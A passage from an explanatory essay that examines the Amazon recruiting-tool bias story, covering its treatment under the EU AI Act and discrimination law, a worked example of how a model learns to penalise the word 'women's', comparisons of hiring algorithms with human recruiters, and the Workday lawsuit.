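On the same page, the White House notes that bias testing has sometimes led companies to change a product or not launch it, "preventing harm to the public". Amazon's tool could almost have been an example of that instead, since the company noticed the bias, tried to correct it and eventually dropped the project. The example is imperfect because recruiters saw some of the recommendations and the bias may not have been the main reason Amazon stopped, but it fits the facts at least as well as a story about rejected applicants does.

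### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats most recruitment software as high-risk. Point 4 of its Annex III covers AI systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. High-risk systems are subject to rules on training data, documentation, human oversight and monitoring. Developers have to examine their data for possible biases, whereas a New York audit mainly covers results.

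Amazon's tool fits this category more easily than it fits New York's definition. The Act classifies a system by its purpose, so the weight a recruiter gives the score matters less. Recruitment can also include looking for people who haven't applied. The Act makes an exception for systems that do only minor or preparatory work, but not if they profile people, and rating somebody from a résumé would normally count as profiling.

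The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a system into service, so the tool could still have fallen outside it as an experiment. But Amazon would struggle to call the tool an experiment if its recruiters used the recommendations to find people for real vacancies.

Recital 57, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, explains the reasoning behind point 4. It says that such systems may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination, and it mentions women first among the groups at risk. The recital does not name Amazon or any other company, though readers who know the Amazon story will probably think of it. It also mentions age, disability, racial or ethnic origin and sexual orientation, none of which Dastin reported on.

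The legislative history makes it hard to credit any single case with putting recruitment on the high-risk list. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), preparatory work began in 2018 with a group of 52 experts, whom the Commission had appointed that June, four months before Dastin's story. A later policy paper on AI drew more than 1,250 comments. The Commission then compared options that ranged from a voluntary label to mandatory rules for all AI. Some of the people involved must have known about Amazon's widely reported tool, but that does not show that it was the reason recruitment was listed.

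The high-risk rules were due to apply to employers from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and the date for recruitment systems is now reportedly December 2027. Existing EU discrimination law applies in the meantime, and *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* examines that law using a hypothetical case in which Amazon had used the tool in the EU.

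The analysis depends on the difference between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating somebody less favourably because of a characteristic such as sex, and an employer can rarely justify it. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts one sex at a particular disadvantage. An employer can justify the criterion by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

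The tool's behaviour seems to have features of both direct and indirect discrimination. Marking down the word "women's" comes close to penalising sex itself, because hardly any men would have it on their résumés. A preference for "executed" and "captured" looks more like a neutral criterion with unequal effects. To prove indirect discrimination, a claimant would normally want the missing figures for men and women. A claim of direct discrimination over the word "women's" would depend less on those figures, but the claimant would still have to find out that the software had penalised the word.

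## Whether the example is overused or oversimplified

People can object that the Amazon example rests on thin evidence, that the usual explanation for the bias is incomplete, that the example leaves out how human recruiters would have done, or that better evidence now exists. All four objections have some force. The replies vary in strength, and some work only if the person citing the case makes a modest claim.

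### One news story about an experimental tool

The case rests on one Reuters article, and Amazon denies that its recruiters used the tool to evaluate candidates. Later citations add no evidence because they all rely on that article.

The best reply is that deployment affects whether the tool hurt anyone, but not what the models learned. If they gave "women's" a negative weight, they did so when Amazon trained them, whether or not a recruiter saw the scores. Amazon's denial also covers only the tool's use, and Dastin reports no denial of the penalty. Amazon's silence doesn't confirm the penalty, but the company had an obvious reason to correct the story if that part was wrong.

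The Amazon case is enough to show that a model can learn to penalise a proxy for sex without anyone intending it, but not how often hiring tools do this or how many women lost jobs because of it.

The near-random results weaken the reply a little, because if a model has learned mostly noise, its weight on any particular word could be noise too. Dastin's sources described the penalty as a pattern, but he gives no figures to confirm it.

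### Whether mostly male data explain the penalty

The usual explanation, that the models learned to prefer men because most of the past résumés came from men, is incomplete.

Suppose 9,000 men and 1,000 women have applied to a company. The word "women's" appears on 10% of the women's résumés and on none of the men's, so 100 of the 10,000 résumés contain it. A simple model could weight the word by comparing how often it appears among people the company selected and people it rejected:

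weight = ln (share of selected résumés with the word ÷ share of rejected résumés with the word)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A word with a weight of zero has no effect on a candidate's score, and a word with a negative weight lowers it.

If recruiters select 10% of the men and 10% of the women, they choose 1,000 people. If they also select women whose résumés contain the word at the same rate as other women, the word appears in 10 of the 1,000 selected résumés and 90 of the 9,000 rejected ones. That is 1% of each group, so the model gives the word zero weight even though the data are 90% male.

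Now suppose recruiters select 10% of the men but only 5% of the women. The word appears on 5 of the 950 selected résumés, or 0.53%, and on 95 of the 9,050 rejected ones, or 1.05%. The word's weight is about -0.69, which in a model of this kind halves a candidate's odds. The penalty comes from the difference in selection rates, so it is the same whether recruiters were prejudiced or had some legitimate reason for choosing a smaller share of the women.

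A model could also learn to penalise the word without any record of rejections. Suppose engineers train it to recognise people who resemble past applicants, using web profiles for contrast. If 30% of those profiles belong to women and they use the word at the same rate, it appears on 3% of the profiles but 1% of the applicants' résumés. The weight is then about -1.10, a bigger penalty than before, even though no recruiter has treated anyone unfairly.

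| What the model compares | Share with "women's" | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Selected and rejected applicants, with equal selection rates | 1% and 1% | 0 |
| Selected and rejected applicants, with women selected half as often | 0.53% and 1.05% | -0.69 |
| Past applicants and web profiles | 1% and 3% | -1.10 |

The usual explanation is complete only for the design in the last row. Dastin doesn't say which design Amazon used, but a comparison with web profiles is plausible for a team that wanted to crawl the web for candidates. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hiring-software firm Pymetrics has built models in a similar way, with at least 50 current employees in a role as positive examples and random profiles from its own database as negative ones.

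In defence of the usual explanation, a shortage of women can make the bias worse even when it isn't the original cause. If half the applicants in the second row had been women, with the same unequal selection rates, the weight would have been about -0.43 instead of -0.69. Small numbers also make weights less reliable. In the first row, only 10 selected résumés contain the word. If chance had made it 7, the weight would have been about -0.39 without any unfairness, though chance could equally have pushed the weight above zero. Each of Amazon's models was for a particular job and location, so some may have had very few women's résumés to learn from.

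### When biased recruiters produce the opposite bias

Contrary to a common belief, a model trained on biased selection decisions isn't always biased in the same direction. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that the result depends on what the model predicts and whose records it learns from.

A manager might hire men expected to score at least 60 out of 100 on the job, but women only if they are expected to score at least 80. The manager would judge candidates partly on things no one records, such as how they come across in conversation. Fewer women would be hired, but they would tend to perform better than the hired men with similar résumés. If engineers then trained a model to predict performance using only the people the company hired, it would predict higher scores for women than for men with similar résumés, and could even give the word "women's" a positive weight.

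Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. In their model, the more biased the manager is against a group, the more the algorithm favours that group. This happens when the employer sees performance only for people it hires, the manager holds one group to a higher standard, and the manager knows relevant things that are missing from the data. They also assume the employer measures performance fairly. If supervisors rate women unfairly low after hiring them, women's advantage could disappear.

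If the model instead predicts the manager's decision for all applicants, it will be biased in the same direction as the manager. The same happens if engineers count every rejected applicant as a failure, because the manager's prejudice is then part of the outcome the model learns. Rambachan and Roth tested all three versions on New York police records, creating data sets with different degrees of bias in whom officers searched, and the results matched their theory.

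This makes it more important that Dastin's story doesn't say what the model was trained to predict. The penalty he reports is consistent with a model that predicted recruiters' choices, or one that compared applicants with a wider population. It fits less easily with a model that learned from fair performance ratings of the people Amazon hired. But we can't infer the training label from the penalty, because biased ratings or a small sample could also have produced the penalty.

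Rambachan and Roth find that when group membership (here, sex) is removed from the data, bias reversal still occurs if the model can fully reconstruct it from other features, but the effect can go in either direction if it can't. Résumés probably don't allow full reconstruction. The word "women's" identifies some women very well, but in the invented example 90% of women don't use it.

### The missing comparison with human recruiters

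Dastin didn't report how women fared with Amazon's human recruiters. Maude Lavanchy, a research associate at the business school IMD, raises this objection in its article *Amazon's sexist hiring algorithm could still be better than a human*. She argues that people expect algorithms to be free of discrimination although humans rarely are, and that a biased algorithm may still be an improvement on them. Her main evidence is a study of bail decisions, not hiring. She also says the tool learned from its own predictions and so got stuck in a pattern of sexism, a detail that isn't in Dastin's story.

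*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) provides more relevant evidence. A large company trained an algorithm on its past hiring data to predict which applicants for software engineering jobs would pass its interviews. In a field experiment, the algorithm randomly overrode experienced human screeners' choices of whom to interview. Candidates picked only by the algorithm were 14% more likely to pass a double-blind interview and get an offer than those picked by both. They were also more productive once hired. The algorithm increased the hiring of women, racial minorities and people from less prestigious colleges.

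Cowgill argues that human screeners are inconsistent as well as biased. They sometimes interview people they would normally turn down, and if enough of those people do well, the algorithm can learn to select similar candidates. If the screeners are biased but too consistent, the algorithm copies or worsens their bias. Amazon's recruiters could have fit either description.

Cowgill also shows that a negative weight doesn't establish whether an algorithm leaves a group worse off. If recruiters informally deduct two stars for the word "women's" and an algorithm deducts half a star, women with the word on their résumés would do better with the algorithm. In Cowgill's experiment, the algorithm's weights often pointed in the opposite direction from its effect on candidates. This is probably the most serious problem with citing the Amazon story as evidence that the tool made hiring less fair, because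 a negative weight is nearly all the story provides.

A more recent study, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), compares recruiters, software and a combination of the two, using records from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Recruiters there search more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, the software has first shown them 100 recommended candidates, whom they can inspect or skip. This work, known as sourcing, resembles what Dastin's sources said Amazon's recruiters did with their tool.

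The data cover 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. For each method, Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which women were chosen by the rate for men, so 1 means parity. Recruiters who skipped the recommendations had an average ratio of 0.813. The software's top recommendations alone would have produced a ratio of 0.699. Recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then usually searched for more people came closest to parity, with a ratio of 0.854.

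On these figures, the software was less fair to women than the recruiters were, the opposite of what Lavanchy's argument would suggest. But recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, partly based on how difficult a job seemed and what industry it was in. The 0.854 may therefore reflect the kinds of vacancies as well as the benefits of combining people and software. The platform also hid candidates' names, photos and gender from recruiters, so the human result may not apply where recruiters can see them.

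Other experiments have produced results more favorable to hiring software. Avery, an economist at Monash University, and colleagues found that giving evaluators applicants' AI scores closed a gender gap that otherwise disadvantaged women. They calculated that the AI would reduce gender diversity only if it were substantially biased against women. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a field experiment with recorded interviews, found that an AI assessment predicted applicants' later success in finding work substantially better than human recruiters did.

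Human review can also fail to correct a biased tool. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations using simulated AI recommendations biased toward candidates of particular races. The recommendations limited people's independence. Norton (2026), in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, describes two University of Washington studies as a warning against relying on human review as a safeguard. The Danish recruiters did better and chose a more balanced group from the recommendations than the software's ranking would have given.

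Lavanchy's comparison with humans helps an employer decide whether to use a tool, but it doesn't make an arbitrary penalty acceptable. A company that finds its software marking down résumés containing the word "women's" should fix it even if its recruiters are worse. There is also little reason to think Amazon's tool would have been an improvement. The algorithm in Cowgill's experiment found better candidates, whereas Amazon's often recommended unqualified ones.

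### Evidence from tools in use

In 2018 few outsiders could study hiring software, so it was hard to get better evidence than a leaked account of an experiment. Bommasani and colleagues have since obtained data from pymetrics covering about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and employers typically rejected those the algorithm didn't recommend.

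Bommasani and colleagues looked for positions where a racial group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. They found no such disparity when they pooled all the applications. The algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of about 0.90. But when they examined positions separately, 10.6% had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and these positions received about 26% of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% and about 15%. Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model, and the games contained nothing as obvious as the word "women's".

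They also found that 4% of people who applied for ten positions received no recommendation for any of them, more than one would expect if the decisions were independent. When several companies use the same vendor, its mistakes can affect an applicant at each of them. The Amazon story doesn't show this problem because it concerns one employer.

Only about 40% of applicants in the study gave their race, the data come from a single vendor, and Bommasani and colleagues don't know whom employers eventually hired or whether the rejected applicants would have done the jobs well. The study is much stronger evidence about deployed hiring tools than Dastin's story, but it doesn't show that a résumé model penalises women, because its adverse-impact findings concern race and the software scored games instead of résumés.

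Better evidence can be retold carelessly too. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary at Stanford HAI, says that 26% of Black applicants applied to positions where the system discriminated against them. The paper gives 30.7% for applicants and 26% for applications. The summary also says that the tools "increase racial bias", but the paper doesn't compare the racial gap with the one human screeners would have produced for the same jobs.

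Tests of large language models complicate the Amazon example in another way. In VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, researchers summarise a large randomised experiment from 2025 in which they gave leading models résumés with identical qualifications. The models systematically favoured female candidates and disadvantaged Black men. Someone who knew only the Amazon story would probably have expected bias against women, and might not have thought to examine sex and race together.

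### The Workday lawsuit

The most prominent legal test involves Workday, whose software helps thousands of employers handle applications. Job seekers sued in 2023, alleging that its AI tools discriminate by race, sex, age and disability. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants could join. Workday objected that the group could include hundreds of millions of people, but she replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

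In June 2026 Lin rejected most of Workday's attempt to dismiss newer claims. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that these include a claim that the software can screen out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment. Workday denies the allegations and says that its tools consider only qualifications and don't make hiring decisions.

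More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes how Workday asked Lin on 10 November 2026 to break up that group and to refuse class-action status for the other claims. The company argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of them. It adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, whether or not the employer had switched on the disputed features. This is a weak test, since most applicants to any popular employer can expect to be rejected or hear nothing. Lin is due to hear both requests on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

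The lawsuit may eventually produce evidence about real applicants and a judgment on who is responsible, both of which the Amazon story lacks. Its allegations are still disputed, so for now it can't replace Amazon as an example of bias that a company found in its own tool.

The strongest defence of the Amazon example is that beginners need a simple case, and the pymetrics findings are much harder to explain. That is a reason to start with Amazon, but not to teach it alone. The example also works better when a teacher presents it as a model learning an unjustified preference from its data than as evidence that "AI prefers men", which is wrong for some of the language models researchers have tested.
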